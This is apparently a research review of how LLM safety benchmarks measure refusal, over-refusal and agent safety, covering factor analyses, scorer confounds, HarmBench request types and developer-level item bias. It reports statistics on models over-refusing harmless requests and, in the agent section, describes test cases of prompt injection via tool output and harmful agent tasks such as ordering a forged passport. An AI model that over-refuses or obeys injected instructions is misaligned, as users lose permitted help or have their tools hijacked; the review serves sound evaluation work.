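However, the comparison has the same weakness as the format analysis. All three over-refusal tests use free text and the same judge, Qwen3-30B, while none of the capability tests in the comparison use a judge. Either a shared trait or a shared method would make the over-refusal tests agree with each other.

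Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Because the two kinds of test score refusals in opposite directions, their scores correlated at −0.42. OR-Bench, XSTest and SGXSTest each include both kinds of test, with the same judge and format. If a shared judge and format were enough to make benchmarks rank models alike, the correlation should have been positive.

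A shared judge could still contribute to a negative correlation. If it misclassifies a model's cautious answers as refusals, that model scores higher on harmful requests and lower on harmless ones. The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.48, when Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen3-30B as the judge, so it is not specific to one judge.

At the item level, separate traits improved predictions more for refusal paired with over-refusal than for any other pairing. This suggests two distinct properties, but the 0.062 may instead reflect one trait scored in opposite directions. The shared-trait version assumes that a higher θ makes a model more likely to pass both tests, so it cannot represent a single readiness to refuse that helps on one test and hurts on the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests to avoid this problem when comparing them with capability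 tests, but they do not describe doing so for this pair.

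## Eight safety benchmarks, three factors and three kinds of scorer

Desai and colleagues could not fully separate concept from format, because a judge scored nearly all of their refusal tests. In a larger study of safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 chat models on eight benchmarks and found three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Benchmarks within each factor also tend to have similar scorers, so concept and scoring method overlap in this study too.

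### From answers to factors

The researchers first fitted an item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model one estimated level, θ, per benchmark. They then correlated the eight sets of θ values across AI models and looked for a few factors that could reproduce the correlations. They allowed the factors to correlate, since an AI model that does well on one kind of safety may also do well on another.

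Removing those on which all models got the same result left 5,067 prompts. The factor analysis used 134 of the 192 models. It excluded 23 that lacked valid answers on at least one benchmark and another 35 that had at least one answer a judge had failed to score.

Estimates of how sharply each prompt separates models (its discrimination) are unstable because there are far more prompts than models. In one check, the researchers split the models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. Those prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

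Random scoring errors weaken the correlations between θ values, so the researchers describe their correlations as conservative. But a scorer's consistent errors can strengthen the correlations between benchmarks that use that scorer.

### The number of factors

One factor explains 47% of the variance in the θ values, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The comparative fit index measures the improvement over assuming that all the benchmarks are unrelated. It is 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, and the conventional minimum is 0.95. A second measure, of misfit, did not meet its conventional standard with any number of factors.

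Other checks on the number of factors gave mixed results. One method of comparing the results with random data supported three factors, and another supported two. The researchers also fitted a single statistical model to all the prompts. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out models' answers by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. A criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured two dimensions. They conclude that there are at least two dimensions and that the evidence for a third is weaker.

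The truthfulness and contextual harm factors have only two benchmarks each, which is a weak basis for a factor. In the simplest case, the only constraint on the two benchmarks' loadings is that their product equals the correlation between the benchmarks. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52, which could come from loadings of 0.72 and 0.72 or of 0.90 and 0.58.

### The match between factors and scorers

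Two of the benchmarks are new here. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether models still refuse a request when it is rewritten in a different style. Health-ORSC, from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), contains health prompts on the border between harmless and harmful.

| Benchmark | What it tests, according to the paper | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
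| HarmBench | Refusing harm | Language model judge | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harm | Language model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harm | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harm | Trained classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
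| AdvBench | Refusing harm | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

Language models grade all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, and string matching scores both benchmarks in the contextual harm factor. The paper lists the scorers but does not comment on this pattern. The five benchmarks that it labels as tests of refusing harm are spread over all three factors. The three graded by language models are in the refusal factor, while Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench, which use other kinds of scorer, are in one each of the other two.

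Four language model graders, two string matchers and two other scorers can be assigned to the eight benchmarks in 8!/(4! × 2! × 2!) = 420 ways. Two of these reproduce the three groups, because the two pairs of benchmarks could exchange scorers. The chance that a random assignment matches the groups perfectly is therefore 1 in 210.

This figure overstates the evidence, because the division into three kinds of scorer was made after the factors were known. The paper lists five kinds, and the main reason to group the classifier with the text-similarity model is that doing so makes the groups match the factors. If any merger of the five kinds into three is allowed, the groups can match the factors perfectly whenever the three language model judges share a factor and the two string matchers share a factor. That happens in 8 of 560 arrangements, or 1 in 70. Even 1 in 70 doesn't account for other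 features that might have matched the factors by chance, such as the age of the benchmarks.

Benchmark builders also choose scorers partly to suit the content, so content and scorer are confounded. TruthfulQA, for example, comes with reference answers, which makes a similarity score a natural choice.

### Content and method in each factor

**Refusal strictness** has the strongest evidence of being a real trait. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and their scores correlate at 0.89 even though a general-purpose judge grades one and a fine-tuned model grades the other. The two graders may share some biases, but the similar content is enough to explain the high correlation.

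Content less easily explains why AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are missing from this factor. The reason may be difficulty. If nearly every model refuses AdvBench's blunt requests, its scores separate only the least safe models, while HarmBench also separates those in the middle. Scores on harm tests can also split into separate dimensions without a change of scorer. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found that HarmBench alone needed more than one dimension even though the same two judges scored every answer.

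**Contextual harm** looks the most like a method factor. The name suits Health-ORSC but not AdvBench, whose requests are direct. String matching scores a model on the words it uses to refuse, and newer models often decline part of a request without a set phrase. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' own tests on 1,000 hard but harmless prompts, keyword matching counted 0.1% of Qwen-Max's replies as refusals, compared with 81.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. A language model judge rated only about 70% of Qwen-Max's replies as at least partial answers. Some of the rest may have been refusals in words not on the keyword list.

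Shared prompts are unlikely to explain the 0.58 correlation between these two benchmarks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues started from harmful prompts in seven existing datasets, including AdvBench, but they count only 88 health prompts in AdvBench, 58 in Do-Not-Answer and 56 in HarmBench, compared with 1,800 in a medical dataset.

The method explanation depends on how the study scored Health-ORSC. The original Health-ORSC is an over-refusal test, so a model does well by answering. If the study kept that scoring, a string matcher that missed a model's refusals would lower the model's AdvBench score and raise its Health-ORSC score, making the correlation more negative. If refusals counted as passes on both benchmarks, the same error would make the correlation more positive. The label "contextual harm" suggests that refusals counted as passes on Health-ORSC, but the paper states the scoring direction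 only for harmful requests in general, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA.

**Truthfulness** is hard to explain by either shared content or a shared scoring method. Do-Not-Answer includes requests for harmful medical advice, so a model that corrects false beliefs might do well on both it and TruthfulQA, but this is a guess. The two scorers have little in common and are hard to treat as one method. When the researchers collected answers from the same models again, the verdicts changed on a median of 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer prompts and 25% of TruthfulQA prompts.

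The benchmarks also do not divide neatly among the factors. The refusal strictness and truthfulness factors are almost uncorrelated (0.01), but AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56. If AHB depended only on refusal strictness and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness, their correlation would be close to zero.

In a post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they interpreted the factors from their content and that the names need more validation. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects to this kind of analysis in general, on the grounds that factors researchers interpret after fitting them are a product of the analysis, not a hypothesis that the data could have rejected.

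### Why OR-Bench-Hard is reversed

OR-Bench-Hard, which scores models higher for answering harmless requests, correlates negatively with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77). Desai and colleagues found a weaker trade-off of the same kind. The obvious explanation is that more cautious models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

As in their study, a judge that mistakes cautious answers for refusals would produce the same pattern. In the equation for one score, caution and judge bias both have a plus sign for the harm score and a minus sign for the over-refusal score. If caution and judge bias are uncorrelated and have the same weights in both tests, the correlation between the two scores is −(λ² + μ²). A correlation of −0.7 could come entirely from caution, or 0.4 of it could come from caution and 0.3 from the judge.

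Such errors are plausible because many replies fall between refusing and complying. *OR-Bench* (2024) calls refusal a "false binary" for this reason. However, in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges' over-refusal scores correlated at 0.990, so an error specific to one judge is unlikely to explain much. Their harmful-compliance scores correlated at only 0.356 on borderline replies, which makes the harm benchmarks more doubtful than the over-refusal ones.

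The trade-off also appears without a language model judge. Using keyword matching, Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that recent GPT models refused the most harmful health prompts and also most of the harmless ones, while specialised medical models refused few of either. Keyword matching can also mistake warnings for refusals, so this result doesn't rule out scoring error. But real caution seems more likely to explain most of the negative correlation.

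Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes a combined refusal score more coherent. The average correlation among OR-Bench-Hard, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rises from −0.18 to 0.78. But refusing harmless requests then raises a model's combined score, so the score measures strictness, not overall safety.

### Rescoring the answers

The researchers scored each benchmark only with its prescribed scorer. Apart from the repeated runs, their only evidence about scorer errors comes from an extra check of the item response model. They added a minimum probability of passing to each prompt, as one would for a multiple-choice exam where students can guess. By one standard criterion, this improved the fit only for HarmBench, and they suggest that a lenient judge may sometimes pass harmful replies. AHB and OR-Bench-Hard also use language model judges but showed no improvement,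 so not all the judged benchmarks seem to share this leniency.

The best test would be to regrade all the answers with one common scorer. If AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer then joined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, the different scorers probably caused the original split. If the three groups stayed the same, content would be the better explanation.

A common scorer would add the same bias to all eight benchmarks, which could merge the factors even if the benchmarks measure different things. A second common scorer would help detect this. A smaller experiment could grade AdvBench and HarmBench by both string matching and a language model judge. If HarmBench's string-matching scores agreed better with AdvBench's string-matching scores than with HarmBench's judge scores, the scorer would matter more than the benchmark. TruthfulQA would still need its own rubric, because its judge has to decide whether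 an answer is true, not whether it is a refusal.

The researchers have released their data, so none of this requires new answers from the models. Rescoring every answer from the 134 models would take about 680,000 verdicts, but rescoring 100 prompts per benchmark would take only about 107,000. Other datasets can also be rescored, such as Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data, in which 26 models were scored with a list of refusal phrases. These data include the full replies, so a language model can grade them again.

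### BenchMIRT and a shared classifier

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, was designed to find out which abilities benchmarks measure, but it includes several harm benchmarks that do share a scorer. Ai2 fitted an item response model with several dimensions to 100 open models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The analysis did not use labels separating the two kinds of benchmark. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

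*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on Ai2's language models, describes how the ten safety tests are scored. The table combines those descriptions with BenchMIRT's correlations. It omits the signs of the safety correlations because the direction of such a dimension is arbitrary.

| Safety benchmark | Scorer | Correlation with safety (size) | Correlation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakTrigger | WildGuard classifier | 0.91 | 0.27 |
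| HarmBench | WildGuard classifier | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuard classifier | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Do-Anything-Now | WildGuard classifier | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| WildGuardTest | WildGuard classifier | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| XSTest | WildGuard classifier | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| StrongREJECT | Its own classifier | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| ToxiGen | Its own classifier | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| BBQ | Program reads the chosen letter | 0.06 | 0.85 |
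| WMDP | Program reads the chosen letter | 0.21 | −0.89 |

Only the two multiple-choice tests, BBQ and WMDP, clearly track reasoning instead of safety. Ai2 concludes that a low BBQ score may reflect weak reasoning, which agrees with Desai and colleagues' findings. The answer format could also contribute. According to *Olmo 3*, an answer counts as correct only if the program can find a properly formatted letter at the end, and WMDP treats wrong answers as safe. A model that ignores the format therefore loses points on BBQ and gains them on WMDP. Weak reasoning has the same two effects, so the correlations cannot distinguish it from a failure to follow the format.

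Five tests of harmful or adversarial requests that use the WildGuard classifier all correlate strongly with the same safety dimension, whereas the five harm tests in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, which used different scorers, fell into three factors. A scorer effect would produce this contrast, but the two studies also used different benchmarks, models and statistical methods. StrongREJECT is evidence against a pure scorer effect, because it has its own classifier and still correlates with the safety dimension at 0.84.

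Tests with the same scorer can also follow different dimensions. XSTest, half of which tests over-refusal, follows the safety dimension much less closely than the other tests scored by WildGuard. Scores on WildJailbreak's 250 harmless prompts lean towards the reasoning dimension, but this is weak evidence because most models in the *Olmo 3* report answered more than 95% of them. Scores on HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text also lean towards reasoning, while scores on its other requests follow safety. WildGuard scores both kinds of request, so the scorer cannot explain the difference.

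## HarmBench divided by type of request and by type of harm

The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found are hard to interpret because the benchmarks differ in both content and scorer. Within a single benchmark, a researcher can hold the scorer constant, as Stewart and colleagues did with HarmBench in an October 2026 audit. HarmBench is useful for this because its builders labelled every request by both its form and the harm involved.

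Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, divided 400 text requests into three forms:

- **Direct requests** (200) simply state the harmful task.
- **Contextual requests** (100) come with background material. One gives a profile of a voter and asks for an email persuading her that a party rigged an election.
- **Copyright requests** (100) ask for the text of protected books or song lyrics.

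The second set of labels covers seven harms: copyright violations, cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities, chemical and biological harm, harassment, and general harm. Most include both direct and contextual requests. The exception is copyright, whose 100 requests are also a separate category in the division by type of request.

### Saturation in HELM Safety

The answers come from HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues wanted to know whether "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, is a single measurable property. Four of the five benchmarks, all except BBQ, could plausibly measure it, but three of those were saturated. As *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explains, a benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Average pass rates were 92% to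 94% on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful half of XSTest, compared with 67% on HarmBench.

The HELM Safety scores in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) show the effect on the overall average:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | BBQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
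| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

HarmBench accounts for about 80% of the gap between the five-test averages of GPT-5 and Grok-4, so the order of these models depends mostly on that one test.

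HarmBench is also becoming too easy for the strongest models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, which uses the same 81 models as the audit, lists it as saturated. The audit covers a mix of older and newer models, the newest from November 2025, and HELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026, so the audit's results may not hold for current models.

### Predicting hidden answers

Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, graded every reply on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it the best score. This left 398 usable items.

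They then hid 20% of the answers, fitted several item response models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random splits. The simplest versions give each AI model one latent level of safety for all items. Another gives it three levels, one per type of request, and another gives it seven, one per type of harm. Some versions also let items differ in discrimination or have a minimum probability of passing.

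Log-loss measures how good the predictions are. For each hidden answer, it takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The score is the average of these values, so lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every answer would score about 0.63. The last column of the table shows each score as a typical probability (the geometric mean).

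| Statistical model | Levels per AI model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level, varying discrimination | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| One level, equal discrimination | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| One level, varying discrimination and minimum pass probability | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Dimensions found without labels | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three request types, varying discrimination | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
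| Seven harms, varying discrimination | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

Three levels predicted better than the best single level in all five splits. The advantage also appears when every item has the same discrimination (0.263 with three levels and 0.330 with one), so it does not depend on the more complicated versions. But one level is still a good summary, since in Stanford AIMS Lab's analysis a single level ranked a random pass above a random failure 92% of the time.

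Request types and harms perform much more similarly, with a log-loss difference of 0.003, while each score varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.006. Stewart and colleagues chose the request types because they need fewer parameters. Using the seven harms instead would add four levels for each of the 81 models, or 324 in all. AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise extra parameters, are both lower, and so better, for the request types (13,707 against 13,961 for AIC, and 22,183 against 25,080 for BIC). This supports using the simpler description, but it does not show that the form of a request affects models' responses more than the harm does.

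The correlations between levels help explain the near-tie. Levels on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated at 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. In the seven-harm version, the other harms mostly correlated with each other at about 0.65 to 0.85, and with copyright at 0.34 to 0.64. Copyright is thus less closely correlated with the rest in both versions. Because both versions treat it identically, only the other 298 items can distinguish the two divisions.

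Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items to see whether they caused the whole difference between direct and contextual requests. Separate levels for the two types of request still predicted better than one level in every split, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This raises the typical probability given to the actual answer by only about one percentage point. The follow-up did not include a version with six harms, so it does not establish whether type of request or type of harm better explains the remaining items.

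The baseline may also be a problem. The follow-up used the one-level version with varying discrimination, which had done far worse on the full data than the one with equal discrimination. Equal discrimination is a special case of varying discrimination, so the varying version should fit the training answers at least as well. The published AIC values imply that it fitted them worse, which suggests that the estimation procedure or its prior assumptions caused the poor fit. If it also fitted poorly in the follow-up, some of the gain from separating direct and contextual requests could be an artefact.

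Other data show less separation between harms. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed 61 model configurations on MultiJail, which covers 18 harms in ten languages. The first dimension was 7.4 times as large as the second, and they concluded that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, just above their cut-off of 3. Many of the configurations were the same model with different sampling settings, and a single judge graded the replies, which could have strengthened the first dimension. The two studies are still compatible, because a strong general tendency to refuse can exist alongside smaller differences that improve predictions.

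### Copyright and memorised text

A model may fail to reproduce a copyrighted book because it refuses or because it doesn't remember the text. Stewart and colleagues think memorisation is probably why copyright requests separate so clearly from the others. Some models do remember a great deal of text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly exact passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

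The original HarmBench scoring took this difference into account. For requests that don't involve copyright, an attempt at the harmful task counts as a failure even if, for example, the code contains errors, which is meant to separate willingness from ability. Mazeika and colleagues thought a language model judge would struggle to tell whether a reply was an attempt to copy a text or a new work inspired by it. So for copyright, they used a program that compares the reply with the protected text, and counted a failure only if the text appeared. The largest models failed these items more often, though size made no difference to failure rates on the other requests. They suggested that smaller models were unable to reproduce the texts.

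HELM uses its two judges for these items instead. A weak model that invents a plausible chapter might therefore pass or fail depending on how the judges treat imitations. BenchMIRT also found that HarmBench's copyright requests lean towards the reasoning dimension, which suggests that ability plays a part. But the audit did not measure what the models had memorised. Developers may also train models to refuse copyright requests separately from dangerous ones, which would produce the same split without any difference in what the models had memorised.

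### Differential item functioning

If HarmBench measures one property, two models with the same level of that property should have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever built them. Differential item functioning is a violation of this rule. For example, a maths question about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who don't know the game than for pupils equally good at maths who do.

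Combining different abilities into one score can create the same pattern. Suppose two models from different developers each answer 50 direct and 50 copyright requests. The first passes 45 direct and 35 copyright requests, and the second passes 35 direct and 45 copyright requests, so both score 80. If a researcher matches the models on this total, the direct requests appear to favour the first model's developer, because the first model passes 90% of them and the second passes 70%. If the researcher instead compares the first model with others that also pass 90% of direct requests, the difference disappears.

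Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Their main test, the Mantel-Haenszel test, groups models into three bands by estimated ability and compares the two developers' odds of passing each item within each band. If 8 of 10 OpenAI models and 2 of 4 Anthropic models in a band pass an item, the odds are 4 and 1, which gives an odds ratio of 4. The test then combines the bands into one ratio per item. To set a threshold, they simulated 5,000 sets of answers with no developer differences and recorded the most extreme item result in each set. They flagged a real item only if its result was more extreme than 95% of these. A second test used logistic regression, which avoids dividing ability into bands.

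| Models matched on | Items flagged, Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall level | 13 | 17 |
| Level for each request type | 1 | 2 |
| Level for each harm | 2 | 5 |

Most of the flags disappear with either division, so this test doesn't strongly favour dividing by request type over dividing by harm. The two Mantel-Haenszel flags that remain in the seven-harm version both concern cybercrime. Comparing closed models with open-weight ones produced no flags, although the closed models passed 78% of items and the open ones 51%. The test detects differences on particular items between equally able models, not differences in average safety.

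The drop from 13 flags to one looks like an effect of combining different behaviours, as in the example, but Stewart and colleagues warn that it doesn't establish the cause. They calculate the level for each request type from the same items they then test. If one developer had trained its models especially well to refuse copyright requests, matching on the copyright level would hide that real difference. The 32 models are also not independent, which may have inflated the number of flags under the overall score.

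The strict threshold also makes the change look more complete than it is. With a separate 5% threshold for each item, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 items using one overall level and 50 using a separate level for each of the three request types, compared with about 20 expected by chance. By this measure, separating the request types removed many of the developer differences but not all.

Items can also behave unequally because of faults in the test. Zhang, Patel and colleagues used the same idea to find prompts that were harder in one language than a model's general level would predict. Some of the most extreme cases were bad translations. Others were translated accurately, and native speakers pointed to cultural differences.

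### Request form and the judges

When measuring whether a model will help with misinformation, the form of the request is part of the method. But HarmBench's forms also differ in content. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the contextual requests partly to ask for help that a search engine could not provide. When one of them searched online for answers to 20 sampled requests, they found none for the contextual requests, but found answers for half of those from AdvBench. Models also complied with contextual requests more often. That difference could reflect how specific or serious the requests are, not just how they are presented.

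Matched prompts avoid this problem. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) has 47 sets of three biology prompts that keep the task framing the same and change only the risk. HarmBench's direct and contextual requests do not form such sets. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer comparison of forms because it tested nine models on HarmBench with and without text designed to defeat safety training. Adding the text lowered scores by 26% on average. The model rankings with and without it, calculated from the published scores, correlate at 0.77 (interval 0.21 to 0.95). However, resisting an attack may also be a separate trait.

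The same judges scored all three types of request, so a change of scorer cannot have produced the three request-type levels. But as with a common scorer across benchmarks, a bias that affects every item could look like a general tendency to refuse, and errors that depend on the type of request would look like separate levels. Such errors are plausible because all six scorers that Mazeika and colleagues compared with human labels were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate on contextual requests than on direct ones.

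The judges could also have affected the comparison of developers. GPT-4o is one of the 21 OpenAI models in the audit, so it graded its own replies and those of related models. If it favoured them equally on every item, their estimated ability would rise and the matching would hide the bias, but if it favoured them only on some items, those items could be flagged. Kaiyom and colleagues chose their judges for practical reasons, since some alternatives refused to grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of the replies in the hardest case they tried.

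The pass rule hides further differences between replies. A reply that one judge scores 5 and the other scores 4 fails, just as it would if both judges had seen full compliance. A model that refuses but adds some background information could get the same result as one that gives complete instructions. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier, and they caution that a different scorer or threshold could change both the number of dimensions and the flagged items.

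## Agent safety tests with different roles and scorers

In the HarmBench audit, every model had the same role, replying to a request. Tests of AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a terminal, also differ in the role they give the model. In some, the model judges what another agent did, and in others it acts. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one test in place of another. They ran four tests, with the official code and scorers, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

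### Role, trait and scorer

| Test | Model's role | What a safe model does | Scorer | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Judges records of an agent's actions | Tells unsafe records from safe ones | The model's own verdict, compared with human labels | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Acts | Ignores instructions hidden in what a tool returns | Fixed rules | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Acts | Does not complete harmful tasks | Hand-written checks and a language model judge | 19 |
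| AgentDojo | Acts | Ignores hidden instructions | State of the environment after the test | 5 |

In one example from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to call the booking tool. A program reads the tool call from the reply, and replies it cannot parse do not count. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead checks whether the attacker's goal has been achieved, for example whether money has left an account. It avoids using a language model as a judge because hidden instructions that fool the agent might fool the judge too.

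In *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the user is the attacker. One task is to find a forger and order a fake passport. Hand-written checks test whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address. A language model decides only whether the email asks for the passport. The safety score is 1 minus the average share of checks that the agent meets, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

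Each of the four tests has a different scorer. R-Judge also differs from the other three in role and trait, so a low correlation with them could come from any of these differences. In Campbell and Fiske's matrix, this would be a control correlation, which should be low even if both tests are excellent. Only InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure the same trait with different scorers, but five models were too few to compare them usefully. Wang and colleagues therefore do not treat disagreement between the tests as a fault in any of them.

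### Three orders for the same 18 models

Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table ranks them from 1 (safest) to 18, using the published scores. The R-Judge column uses specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels as safe.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15 | 11 | 2 |
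| Llama-3.1-70B | 17 | 15 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 6= | 4 |
| Nova Lite | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Nova Pro | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10 | 2 | 9= |
| GPT-4.1 | 11= | 6= | 9= |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7 | 6= | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11= | 4 | 16 |
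| Mixtral-8x22B | 13 | 10 | 17= |
| Mistral-Large | 14 | 9 | 17= |

For each pair of tests, the rank correlation uses all the models with both scores. It is +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The highest value may partly reflect shared material, because 414 of the 569 records described in *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) came from InjecAgent. The choice of items is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the tests, because all three had a reliability of at least 0.96 when Wang and colleagues compared random halves of each.

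The scoring rule for invalid replies affected how models ranked on InjecAgent. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 replies were valid, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. If every model's invalid replies counted as safe, Llama's score would be 74%, and it would move from 17th to 13th, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The replies are the same under both rules, so the change in rank is method variance.

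### A judge that always answers "unsafe"

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. A judge that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, so its recall is 1. Its verdicts are correct whenever the record happens to be unsafe, so its precision is π. Its score is therefore

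F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the constant answer "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Yuan and colleagues had compared their 11 models with random guessing, which scores 0.513. Of those 11, only GPT-4o, at 0.745, scored higher than the constant answer.

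Llama-3.1-8B is close to a judge that labels every record unsafe. It labeled 96% of the safe records unsafe and, judging by its published scores, nearly all of the unsafe ones too. Its F1 is still about 0.70, almost the same as o3-mini's 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is 0.52 for Llama and 0.76 for o3-mini, compared with 0.5 for a judge that always gives the same answer.

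Other agent datasets allow different shortcuts. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that command length alone predicted the safety label in LinuxArena with an AUC of 0.910.

### The metric and the link to knowledge

Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The verdicts are the same in every row of this table, and only the way of summarising them changes:

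| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA | Correlation with AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 | −0.29 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 | −0.09 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 | −0.05 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 | +0.02 |

R-Judge might seem to measure mostly general ability if only F1 is reported, and to have little to do with ability if only specificity is reported. Specificity depends heavily on how readily a model labels records "unsafe". A model that does so often gets low specificity and high recall, and one that does so rarely gets the reverse, even if both are equally good at telling safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy averages specificity and recall, so much of this difference cancels out and the score depends more on how well the model tells the records apart.

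### From seven models to 18

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64 in their first seven models, which made it look as if models that resisted harmful tasks were worse at recognising safe behaviour.

The first result was always weak, because the usual 95% interval for a correlation of −0.64 across seven models runs from about −0.94 to 0.22. Two unrelated rankings of seven models will have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about 27% of the time. Wang and colleagues found nearly the same rate when they drew random sets of seven from their 18 models.

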